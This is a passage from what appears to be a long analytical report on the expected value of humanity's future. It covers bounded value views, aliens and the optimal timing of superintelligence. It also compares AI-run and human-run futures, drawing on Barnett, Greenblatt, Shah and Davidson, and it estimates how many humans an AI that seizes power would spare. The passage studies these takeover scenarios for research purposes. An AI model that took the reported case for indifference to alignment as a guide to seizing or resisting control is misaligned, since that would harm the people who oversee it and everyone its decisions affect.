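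The other version subtracts bad from good before applying the formula, so a few dystopias hardly matter and F can be high. But if a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, the total is zero, and adding one utopia around one star raises it to 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. They also object that such a view may favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because a small chance of a terrible future can then outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

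OscarD suggested a version that avoids the sudden jump by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill replied that this version still has to measure the difference humanity makes and probably favours extinction too. OscarD accepted both points.

These are serious objections, but people who find linear views even harder to accept may prefer to live with them. For a bounded view, the essay values common-sense utopia at 80%. If that is right and we can expect a future about that good, F is 80%. With S also at 80%, the two problems are equally large.

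Someone who is unsure which view is right faces another version of the two envelopes problem, because the views have no common unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal credence to one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on every view, common-sense utopia is worth 53% of the best feasible future on average, but only 0.01% on the unbounded view.

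They reject this scale because of what it would have implied in the 1920s, when astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than previously thought. On the unbounded view, the best feasible future would have become a billion times better. Fixing that future's value at 1 would then have cut the view's influence over ordinary choices by the same factor. It seems absurd that the view should matter less because more is at stake.

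The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. In the essay's example, a cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option scores much higher on the scale from 0 to 1, but the bold option scores higher on a scale built by comparing the views in pairs.

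### Fragile futures and unlikely survival

Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary, thought the argument from fragility undermines itself. If a great future depends on getting dozens of things right, fixing one of them still leaves the rest wrong. Raising the value of such a future from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the best is a tenfold improvement, but it adds less than a billionth of what was possible. Suppose it is equally likely that wealth and better reasoning instead lead people to a near-best outcome unless something disrupts them. Preventing a one-in-a-million chance of disruption in that case would add about 1,000 times as much expected value. Shulman would therefore focus on preventing disruptions such as an erratic permanent dictatorship.

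MacAskill accepted this for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five, and suggested looking for actions that improve many factors together. Moorhouse added that correlation between the factors raises the expected value even if no single factor improves. In the toy model with five factors, the expected value is 3% if they are independent and 17% if they always rise and fall together.

Other critics doubted that S is high. MacAskill cites forecasts that put the risk of extinction this century at 1% and 4%, and Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk. The two extinction forecasts leave out takeovers that humans survive, so they make S look higher than it is under the model's definition. Seth Herd argued that a risk below 10% is not credible to anyone who has studied alignment closely, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they work on it. A commenter called Arepo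 replied that people who reject the pessimistic arguments have little reason to enter the field or publicise their views.

F's gap remains more important than S's even under quite pessimistic estimates of survival. With F at 10%, F's gap is 9 times as important as S's if the chance of survival is 50%. The two gaps are equally important if that chance is 10%, and S's gap is 11 times as important if it is 1%.

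Very low odds of survival also make it harder to plan for Flourishing. The few worlds that survive would mostly be unusual ones, perhaps where a war or a coup had stopped AI development. Laws and institutions designed for an ordinary future might not outlast such an event.

The commenter JackM objected that surviving one century is not enough, because humanity needs a permanently low level of risk. MacAskill replied that later risk lowers the value of both kinds of work equally, and that the best ways to reduce it, such as wiser decision-making, would look more like work on Flourishing. Arepo offered settlements on other planets as a counterexample, since they could protect humanity for a very long time without making anyone wiser. The model leaves out such settlements because of its assumption that nobody can affect later risk.

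JackM also pointed out that survival is good only if the future is good. The model assumes that F is positive, and the scale ratio grows without limit as F approaches zero. If F is zero, survival has no value, and if it is negative, raising S makes things worse. One participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that we should expect a neutral future because our descendants will probably be very different from us. Moorhouse listed several ways to resist this conclusion, such as trusting future people to work out what is valuable, but admitted that the series makes these positions look harder to defend.

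Another participant shared MacAskill's pessimism about the value of surviving futures but was reluctant to put a number on it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more generally, drawing on Karl Popper's argument that we cannot anticipate today what people will only learn tomorrow. MacAskill agrees that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, so he recommends keeping options open instead of aiming at any particular ideal. But F is a fraction of the best feasible future, so anyone who cannot describe that future has little basis for choosing between 10% and 0.1%. With S at 80%, the scale ratio is 36 if F is 10% and about 4,000 if F is 0.1%.

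A third participant asked why we should aim for a target that, according to the series, we will probably miss, when we could steadily improve the society we have. In the model, steady improvement counts as work on Flourishing (F), and raising F from 10% to 20% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%. On a linear view, though, a change that transformed life for everyone on Earth might raise F by far less than a billionth of a percentage point.

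## Is a future run by AI worse than one run by humans?

The Surviving-Flourishing model treats an AI takeover as a catastrophe if the AI then creates almost nothing of value. Whether it would is a guess, and people who work on AI safety disagree about it. To compare the two futures, one can describe each controller with three factors: the share of resources it turns to something valuable (s), the chance that the resulting minds are conscious (c), and the value per unit of those resources if they are (v). If humans and AIs would reach the same stars, the total amount of resources cancels, which leaves

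V(AI) / V(human) = (s × c × v for AI) / (s × c × v for humans)

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Controller | Share | Chance of consciousness | Value per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Humans | 1% | 90% | 1 | 9 × 10^-3 |
| Humans, lower share | 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 9 × 10^-5 |

If humans would devote 1% of their resources to something valuable, their future is worth 18 times the AI's, but at 0.01% the AI's future is worth about 5.6 times theirs. Both shares are defensible because nobody has evidence about how people would divide up galaxies. The chance of consciousness again affects the comparison much less than this share does.

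### The case for neutrality

Barnett (2024) argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that aligning AIs with human preferences may be about neutral for a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare in the universe as possible, regardless of whose it is. Aligned AIs would satisfy human preferences and unaligned AIs would satisfy their own, and utilitarianism does not favour human preferences over those of AIs.

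The argument would fail if alignment made conscious beings more likely, which it might do if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious themselves. Barnett doubts this, because developers will probably train aligned and unaligned AIs on much the same human data. Consciousness also may not be a rare accident, since octopuses and humans seem to have evolved it separately after their last common ancestor, a very primitive flatworm. And an AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, could still enjoy achieving it, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch.

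The other reason is that aligned AIs might share the wish some people have to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians and many human preferences conflict with that goal. People like to protect nature, for example, even on land that could hold data centres full of conscious AIs. Barnett expects aligned AIs to spend most of their effort on goods and services for the humans alive at the time. That could leave a small human population extremely rich, whereas a utilitarian might prefer a far larger population of poorer AIs.

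Barnett limits the conclusion to total utilitarianism. Anyone who cares especially about the human species, or about people alive today, has strong reasons to want aligned AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett compares unaligned AIs to children, who also grow up with values of their own, and calls the preference for human values largely arbitrary from an impartial perspective.

But good arguments on both sides do not make the expected value neutral. If an AI future is equally likely to be worth 100 human futures or a hundredth of one, the two envelopes problem arises again, and either future can come out ahead on average, depending on which one is the unit. Barnett's "approximately neutral" describes the balance of arguments, which does not determine the average.

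### Value created on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in the comments on Barnett's post that the discussion mostly missed the point. Greenblatt expects nearly all value to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, rather than from side effects of economic activity. Computers designed to run excellent lives could produce far more welfare per operation than computers designed to do a job.

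How much more is the input on which the two part. Call it k, the value of a unit of resources used deliberately divided by the value of a unit used for anything else. Let humans devote 1% of their resources to creating value and AIs only 0.01%, with everything else equal:

- If k is 10, the human future scores 0.01 × 10 + 0.99, or 1.09, and the AI future scores about 1.001. Humans are ahead by 9%, which is close to Barnett's neutrality.
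- If k is a million, the scores are about 10,001 and 101, so the human future is worth 99 times as much.

Barnett in effect argues for a low k. He says most consumption is an attempt to satisfy somebody's preferences, including the preference to be happy, so an AI that gives itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons creates as much welfare as one that builds a second AI to feel the same pleasure. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so they waste most of what they own. His reply is strong for humans, because if ten billion people divided 10^20 stars among themselves, each would own ten billion stars, far more than they could put to good use through private enjoyment. Greenblatt grants that his point is less clear for AIs.

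If k is high, the result depends on which controller would put more resources into creating value and whether it would aim at the right thing, so a high k alone does not favour humans. Greenblatt gives several reasons for expecting humans to do better. One is that very rich people already spend large sums on what they regard as altruism. Another is that trade could let altruists get more for their money. If altruists held 10% of all wealth and everyone else wanted status, the others might buy land on Earth or the most attractive stars, and altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

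Greenblatt also expects thoughtful humans to reach similar moral views after long reflection, and expects less agreement between humans and AIs that have seized power. Even two agents who want to create good experiences could disagree about which are best. One agent might easily value the other's favourite use of a computer at a hundredth of its own favourite use.

Rohin Shah supported Greenblatt with a toy model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans collectively hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's own. An aligned AI gives each of those 1,000 equal weight, so Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds its own random selection from the million. If it also holds 1,000, Shah's values have a 1/1,000 chance of being among them and would then get a weight of 1/1,000, so their expected weight is one in a million. Alignment is therefore 1,000 times better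 by Shah's standards.

That factor comes entirely from the assumption that the AI draws at random from a million options. If training on human data gave the AI a 50% chance of including Shah's values at the same weight, alignment would be only twice as good. Barnett argued that a weak interest in creating happy lives is probably common among intelligent beings, so AIs could easily have as much of it as humans do. Shah doubted this, since humans who became utilitarians probably did so partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy.

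Barnett also asked whether Shah's argument would count against the next generation of humans, whose values will differ from ours too. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. Shah answered that he would worry about descendants who loved war and slavery, but that he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI. The toy model leaves out the correlation between his values and those of future humans, although the size of Shah's advantage depends on it.

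### Which humans and which AIs?

"Humans" and "AI" are broad categories, and most realistic futures would give some control to both. One back-of-the-envelope model from the Effective Altruism Forum therefore has four inputs: the moral alignment of a superintelligent AI's goals, the moral alignment of future human goals, the AI's effect on human agency (the share of decisions that follow someone's expressed preferences), and how much an intervention would change the other three. The model compares a world in which superintelligence arrives suddenly with worlds in which AI safety research booms or AI governance achieves one of its goals.

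A simple way to combine the first three inputs is a weighted average. If human goals score 0.6 for moral alignment and AI goals score 0.3, raising the human share of decisions from 20% to 80% lifts the average from 0.36 to 0.54. If AI goals score 0.7 instead, the same change lowers it from 0.68 to 0.62. The model's author accepts that more human control doesn't guarantee a better outcome, but thinks a good future is much more likely if people deliberately try to shape AI's values.

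Scores like 0.6 and 0.3 make the two controllers look similar. If Greenblatt is right about k, two sets of goals that sound almost equally decent could differ in value by a factor of thousands. A modeller who thinks in ordinary percentages is unlikely to enter numbers that far apart.

It may also be better to compare the humans and AIs likely to seize power than the average human and AI. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to do so. Davidson expects future AIs to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because developers can select training data to encourage good behaviour, whereas evolution and society have often rewarded selfishness. But the people and AIs that seize power are not a random sample. A person who seizes power is probably unusually ruthless, and an AI that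 does so is probably one its developers failed to align.

One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* noticed that this selection could reverse the ranking, because we know much less about what AIs will value. Suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI values follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so the typical AI is better than the typical human. If only the worst 5% of each seize power, the average human usurper scores about −2.1 and the average AI usurper about −5.2. If the standard deviations were equal, the average AI usurper would still score higher. Another commenter recalled that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

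### How much would a slightly kind AI give us?

An AI that took over might spare humanity without using the rest of the universe well. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use about a trillionth. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore keep them alive.

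Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because others, such as aliens it meets later, would reward it. Greenblatt also gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing against other AIs. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough, which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. After adding other ways an AI might kill people, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover and expects about half of all people to die.

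The odds that humans survive a takeover matter more than anything else to the people involved, but they matter very little if value is linear in resources, because a surviving humanity with a billionth of the resources adds at most a billionth to the AI's share s. Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the future much worse even if nobody dies, because the AI would decide how the rest of the resources are used.

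A critic questioned whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies is 20 galaxies, and an AI might care about humans and still prefer the galaxies. Greenblatt answered that the relevant kind of caring is a willingness to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources, however much one could do with that fraction. Greenblatt argued that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic doubted that AIs trained by reinforcement learning would be like people in this respect.

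Another commenter on Redwood Research's post sketched an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would then lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. The commenter concluded that such an AI would delay its expansion to spare humanity but give us nothing more. But with 10^20 stars in reach, a billionth of the total is 10^11 stars, 12,500 times more than the AI would give up to spare us. It would spare humanity only if doing so took less than 8 × 10^-14 of its resources. Greenblatt's figure of "well less than one billionth" allows for a fraction that small but doesn't establish it.

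Competition among AIs could eliminate any kindness they show humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a formal model to derive how much weight an AI must give to human welfare before it leaves humans more than their baseline share. The threshold is κ/(κ + u′), where u′ is the extra benefit humans would get from a slightly larger share and κ acts as the AI's loss from giving it up. If humans gain 999 times what the AI loses, a weight just above 1/1,000 is enough. But if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, one AI below the threshold eventually pushes the human share down to the baseline or lower, however generous the others are.

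### The alien correction

So far the comparison has assumed that the stars will stay unused if nobody from Earth uses them. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that another animal species might develop a civilisation after us, or aliens might settle our part of the universe. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation if only humans died out. They think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

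To correct for aliens, they let f be the expected value of the future before taking aliens into account, and f* the value of the best feasible future. Without us, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources that we would have used. MacAskill and Trammell assume that value is proportional to resources, that aliens use resources as well as we do, and that the two civilisations split whatever both could have used. There are then three cases:

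- If humanity spreads, humans use 1 − A/2 of the resources and aliens use A/2, for a total value of f.
- If Earth falls silent, aliens use A, for a total of fA.
- If a worthless AI from Earth spreads instead of humanity, it takes half of what the aliens would have used, and the total is only fA/2.

The worthless AI is worse than nothing, because it displaces aliens who would have done some good. Compared with that AI, humanity adds f − fA/2. Making the same subtraction from the best feasible future gives MacAskill and Trammell's expression:

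F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

The table works this out for f = 0.1 and f* = 1.

| A | Gain over extinction, f − fA | Gain over a worthless AI, f − fA/2 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 7.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 5.8% |

At A = 0.9, preventing extinction is worth a tenth of what it would be in an empty universe, while preventing a takeover by a worthless AI keeps more than half its value.

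MacAskill and Trammell first present their expression as a comparison with a universe without life from Earth, but that comparison requires subtracting fA. If A is 1, aliens would use everything as well as we would, so no value would be lost without us, yet the printed expression still gives our contribution as f/2. Subtracting fA throughout lowers F to 5.3% at A = 0.5 and 1.1% at A = 0.9. They then recommend a worthless AI takeover as the more natural baseline, which the printed expression does fit.

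Even then, the denominator is based on the assumption that the aliens do as well as we do in the best feasible future. If they instead carry on as before, humanity's best possible gain over the worthless AI is (1 − A/2)f* and its expected gain is (1 − A/2)f. F is then f/f*, or 10%, whatever the value of A.

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) splits the question into how much of our resources other civilisations would take if we didn't, and how well they would use them. Riché's *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming...* gives a best guess of 84% for the first and a deliberately cautious 90% for the second. Their product is about 75%, so preventing extinction through nuclear war or bioweapons would be worth about a quarter as much as in an empty universe. The 84% is a share of what humanity would take with aliens present, so it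 can't simply replace A in the formula above.

Riché's 84% depends on a view in decision theory that treats our choices as evidence about what exact copies of us choose elsewhere in a vast universe. There are more copies in universes where civilisations are common, so those universes get more weight. A more conservative estimate of how common civilisations are gives 64%. If only the direct effects of our own choices count, other civilisations would probably recover much less than half.

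Riché also compares preventing extinction with stopping a misaligned AI from spreading into space. In the simplest version of the model, if others would recover a fraction e of the value, a percentage point of progress on stopping the AI is worth e/(1 − e) times a point on preventing extinction. The ratio is 3 when e is 75%, and the two are worth the same when e is 50%. Replacing 84% with 64% lowers e to about 58% and the ratio to 1.4, so a change in decision theory could easily reverse the order.

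A critic objected to the 90%, arguing that people can steer humanity's future towards what they judge best but have no influence over aliens. Riché replied that the hypothesis concerns the expected value of each civilisation, not how much anyone can change it. But anyone who expects steering to succeed should already count it in humanity's expected value. If steering would make our use of resources twice as good as the aliens', the 90% would fall to 50%, and e would fall from 75% to 42%.

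## Do the numbers favour building advanced AI sooner or later?

This report has so far compared whole futures, but AI developers and governments also influence when advanced AI arrives. A delay gives safety researchers more time, but it also postpones the benefits, and some of them are lost for good.

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if we build the AI now, Δ the amount by which a year's delay would lower that chance, and c the share of the future's value that the year would cost. If a good outcome is worth V, building now has an expected value of (1 − p)V, and waiting a year has an expected value of (1 − p + Δ)(1 − c)V. Waiting is better when

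Δ > c(1 − p) / (1 − c)

If p and c are small, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of value lost by waiting. When p is larger, a smaller reduction is enough, because delay loses nothing in the cases where the AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway. V cancels, so the size of the future doesn't affect the comparison, just as in the Surviving-Flourishing model.

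The key parameter is c, which depends mostly on whose interests count. If all future beings count equally, c is the share of reachable resources lost each year. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Dividing 1% by 10 million years puts c below 10^-9 per year.

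If only people now alive count, c is close to the share of them who die each year, because those who die miss whatever benefits AI would have brought them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion.

The second cost is at least 7.6 million times the first. If a year of safety work would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, that would be a million times what the first view requires and about an eighth of what the second requires. A discount rate can have a similar effect. For someone who counts all future beings but discounts the future by 1% a year, c is about 1%, slightly above the figure for people now alive.

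### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. Bostrom counts about 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If each star can power 10^42 operations per second and a human mind needs 10^17, the stars could support 10^38 minds at once. Every century of delay then loses 10^38 lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29 per second (dividing gives 3 × 10^28). With 10 billion biological humans per star instead, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

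Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who count everyone should put reducing existential risk first, even though these numbers seem to make faster technology more valuable than almost anything else. The assumptions that make the loss from each second of delay so large also make the whole future enormous, and a second is a tiny part of billions of years. Assuming digital rather than biological lives changes the loss per second by about 16 orders of magnitude but doesn't affect the trade-off between speed and safety.

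The 2003 paper also considers the view that only people already alive count. If none of them will live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would not override every other concern. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, speed matters as well as safety, and anyone who holds this view has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe.

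### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom works out that second trade-off in a 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

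When waiting is possible, the best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If t* is zero or negative, the best date is now.

Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. A starting risk of 50% takes 9.4 years to reach it. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, which roughly equals the expected loss from waiting.

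The best delay is short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, and also when it is very fast, because a short wait reduces the risk enough. The table gives the best delay for a starting risk of 50%, and each row adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumptions | 1% of risk removed per year | 10% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
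| Future years discounted at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra life has diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

In the first column, reasonable-looking changes to the other inputs move the best date from now to 29 years away and back. In the last column, they move it by only a few months. The rate of safety progress therefore determines how much the other inputs matter, and nobody has measured that rate. The online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appears to contain a misprint. It gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, but the first version of the model gives 31.4.

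A constant death rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average remaining life, but it implies that 22% of people now alive will die within ten years. At the current rate of 62 million deaths a year, the figure is about 7.6%. Replacing 1/40 with 0.76% lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. But a constant 0.76% is too low, because it would give people another 130 years on average. A model with realistic ages would probably give a launch date between the two.

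Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He assumes that researchers will learn fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but before anyone deploys it widely, since they can then study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk per year until then, 70% a year for the next few months, 25% for a year after that, and less from then on. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. The advice to reach AGI quickly comes largely from the assumed burst of safety progress afterwards.

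Even with a pause and safety tests, the acceptable risk remains high. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the average risk at launch ranges from 4.2% to 20.6%. A cure for ageing that arrived before AGI would reduce the loss from waiting. In a scenario where AGI already exists and the starting risk is 80%, cutting the death rate to 1/1,400 lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18. Halving the discount rate as well lengthens it to 33.8 years.

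Old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually brings the optimal launch date forward. Assuming that life beyond about 70 adds little value makes the date much later, but Bostrom rejects this assumption because the burdens of old age might disappear. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, since a badly run pause could drive development into secret or military projects. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to cite it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible overall view.

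### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Economists have studied this question in terms of consumption, the goods and services people use. The key parameter is γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling, as it does on the bounded views of value discussed earlier.

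Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a rate g each year but has an annual chance δ of ending humanity. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, v is about 6. The best policy is to keep using the AI until

v = g/δ

Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%, so the AI should run until v reaches 10. With today's consumption set at 1, v equals 6 + ln(consumption) when γ is 1. It reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7 × consumption − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% total risk.

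If the annual risk δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and the best policy for either value of γ is never to start. The best policy switches from using AI to never starting when the annual risk rises above 1.67%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", yet when γ is 1, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never to use it if the risk is 2%.

A second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. In the most extreme case, success makes consumption infinite immediately. If γ is above 1 and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk is

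δ* = 1 / {[1 + (γ − 1)v] × [1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d]}

where g₀ is ordinary growth of 2% and d is the effective discount rate, also 2%, which includes mortality. When γ is 2, δ* is 1/(7 × 2), or 7.1%. When γ is 3, it is 1/(13 × 3), or 2.6%. The last column below adds a halving of the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
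|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth, but longer life is worth a great deal. Jones explains that lower mortality and lower extinction risk are measured in the same units, so the falling value of consumption doesn't reduce the benefit of living longer.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI does not extend life, δ* falls towards zero as d does, because more of the future is at stake. But if AI halves mortality, discounting the future less in Jones's example raises the acceptable risk to 91% for γ of 2 or 3. That number comes mainly from the ratio of two effective discount rates, 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without. Lowering both by another 0.04 percentage points would raise the acceptable risk to about 98%.

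Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. According to a correction in August 2025, an error had made the code stop at local optima instead of finding the best answer overall. With the error fixed, some pause was optimal in certain cases.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's arrival as given and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. The US government values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. By that standard, a delay that cut the risk by one percentage point would be worth a full year's output, if no one died because of the delay.

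In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and devoting one year's GDP to the problem would remove a quarter of it. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs and no weight on future generations, the best budget averages 8.1% but is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it.

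In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans and irreversibly takes over decision-making. In the best scenario, the AI shares human goals and the economy grows as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. In others, the AI causes extinction, immediately or later. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the planner could not reduce that risk to zero, it would often be better never to build the AI.

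Only unbounded utility overturns this result, and even then the planner would give up a great deal for safety. In Jones's calculations, the acceptable extinction risk depends heavily on the upper bound on utility. If AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives, the acceptable risk is 7.1% when γ is 2 and 93% when γ is 1.01. Growiec and Prettner cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users attribute about 8 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI, just above the first threshold and far below the second.

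### Published thresholds for going ahead

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques might therefore fail to reduce existential risk, because it could persuade such actors to launch AGI earlier.

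In an online debate about the value of delaying AI, one participant estimated that longtermists should go ahead with building it once another year of delay would cut the risk from AI by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. This threshold is at least 100,000 times the one implied by *Astronomical Waste*. It is higher because other dangers continue during a pause, such as a nuclear war after which the survivors build AI less carefully. If countries could cooperate well enough to remove those dangers too, the threshold would be lower. The same participant suggested a threshold of about 1 percentage point for someone who counts only existing people and gives much less weight to extra wealth and to life beyond 500 years.

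An opponent in the debate thought the longtermist threshold should be much higher, and offered rough values. On a scale where aligned AI tomorrow is worth 100, aligned AI in a century is worth 50, unaligned AI tomorrow 15, and unaligned AI in a century 25. If the change in value is spread evenly over the century and the risk of unaligned AI is 10%, these values imply a threshold of about 0.5 percentage points a year. The opponent's estimate of the loss from delay is high partly because present people, relationships and values will mostly be gone in a hundred years.

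Bostrom's timing formula can turn these losses into dates. The table assumes a starting risk of 50% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. In the first three rows, m₀ is the annual loss from delay and m₁ is zero.

| What a year's delay costs | Annual cost | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cosmic resources only | 10^-9 | 169 years | 0.000001% |
| Lower longtermist threshold | 0.01% | 59 years | 0.09% |
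| Higher longtermist threshold | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Deaths at today's rate | 0.76% | 20 years | 6% |
| Deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |

### Where the models agree

In the table, the annual losses from waiting differ by a factor of 25 million, but the delays differ by only a factor of 18. If risk falls by a constant percentage each year, every tenfold cut in the acceptable risk adds the same delay, about 22 years here. The delays would differ much more if safety progress slowed. If some of the risk could not be removed, a longtermist might wait much less than 169 years, or decide never to launch.

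Bostrom and Jones also agree that much longer lives could justify a large gamble for people alive today. In Bostrom's simplest model, the acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the old remaining lifespan to the new one, which comes to 97%. In Jones's example, with constant births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of up to 50%. The formula is the same, and the results differ mostly because Bostrom assumes a much larger gain in lifespan.

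Effective safety work is worthwhile in all of these models, including those in which an early launch is best. In Bostrom's model, raising safety progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 3.4%. With the higher longtermist threshold, the same increase shortens the delay from 38 years to about 8 and lowers the risk from 0.9% to 0.14%. People who disagree completely about how bad a year of delay is can therefore all gain from faster safety research, provided money or effort can speed it up.

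## Which hidden assumptions have critics found?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom could treat a year's delay as a very small loss because he assumed that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe has billions of years ahead of it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many estimates of the future's value depend on rarely discussed assumptions of this kind. The estimates tend to leave out the dangers of later centuries and to assume that populations grow to carrying capacity, the largest number a region can support.

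### Lasting a billion years

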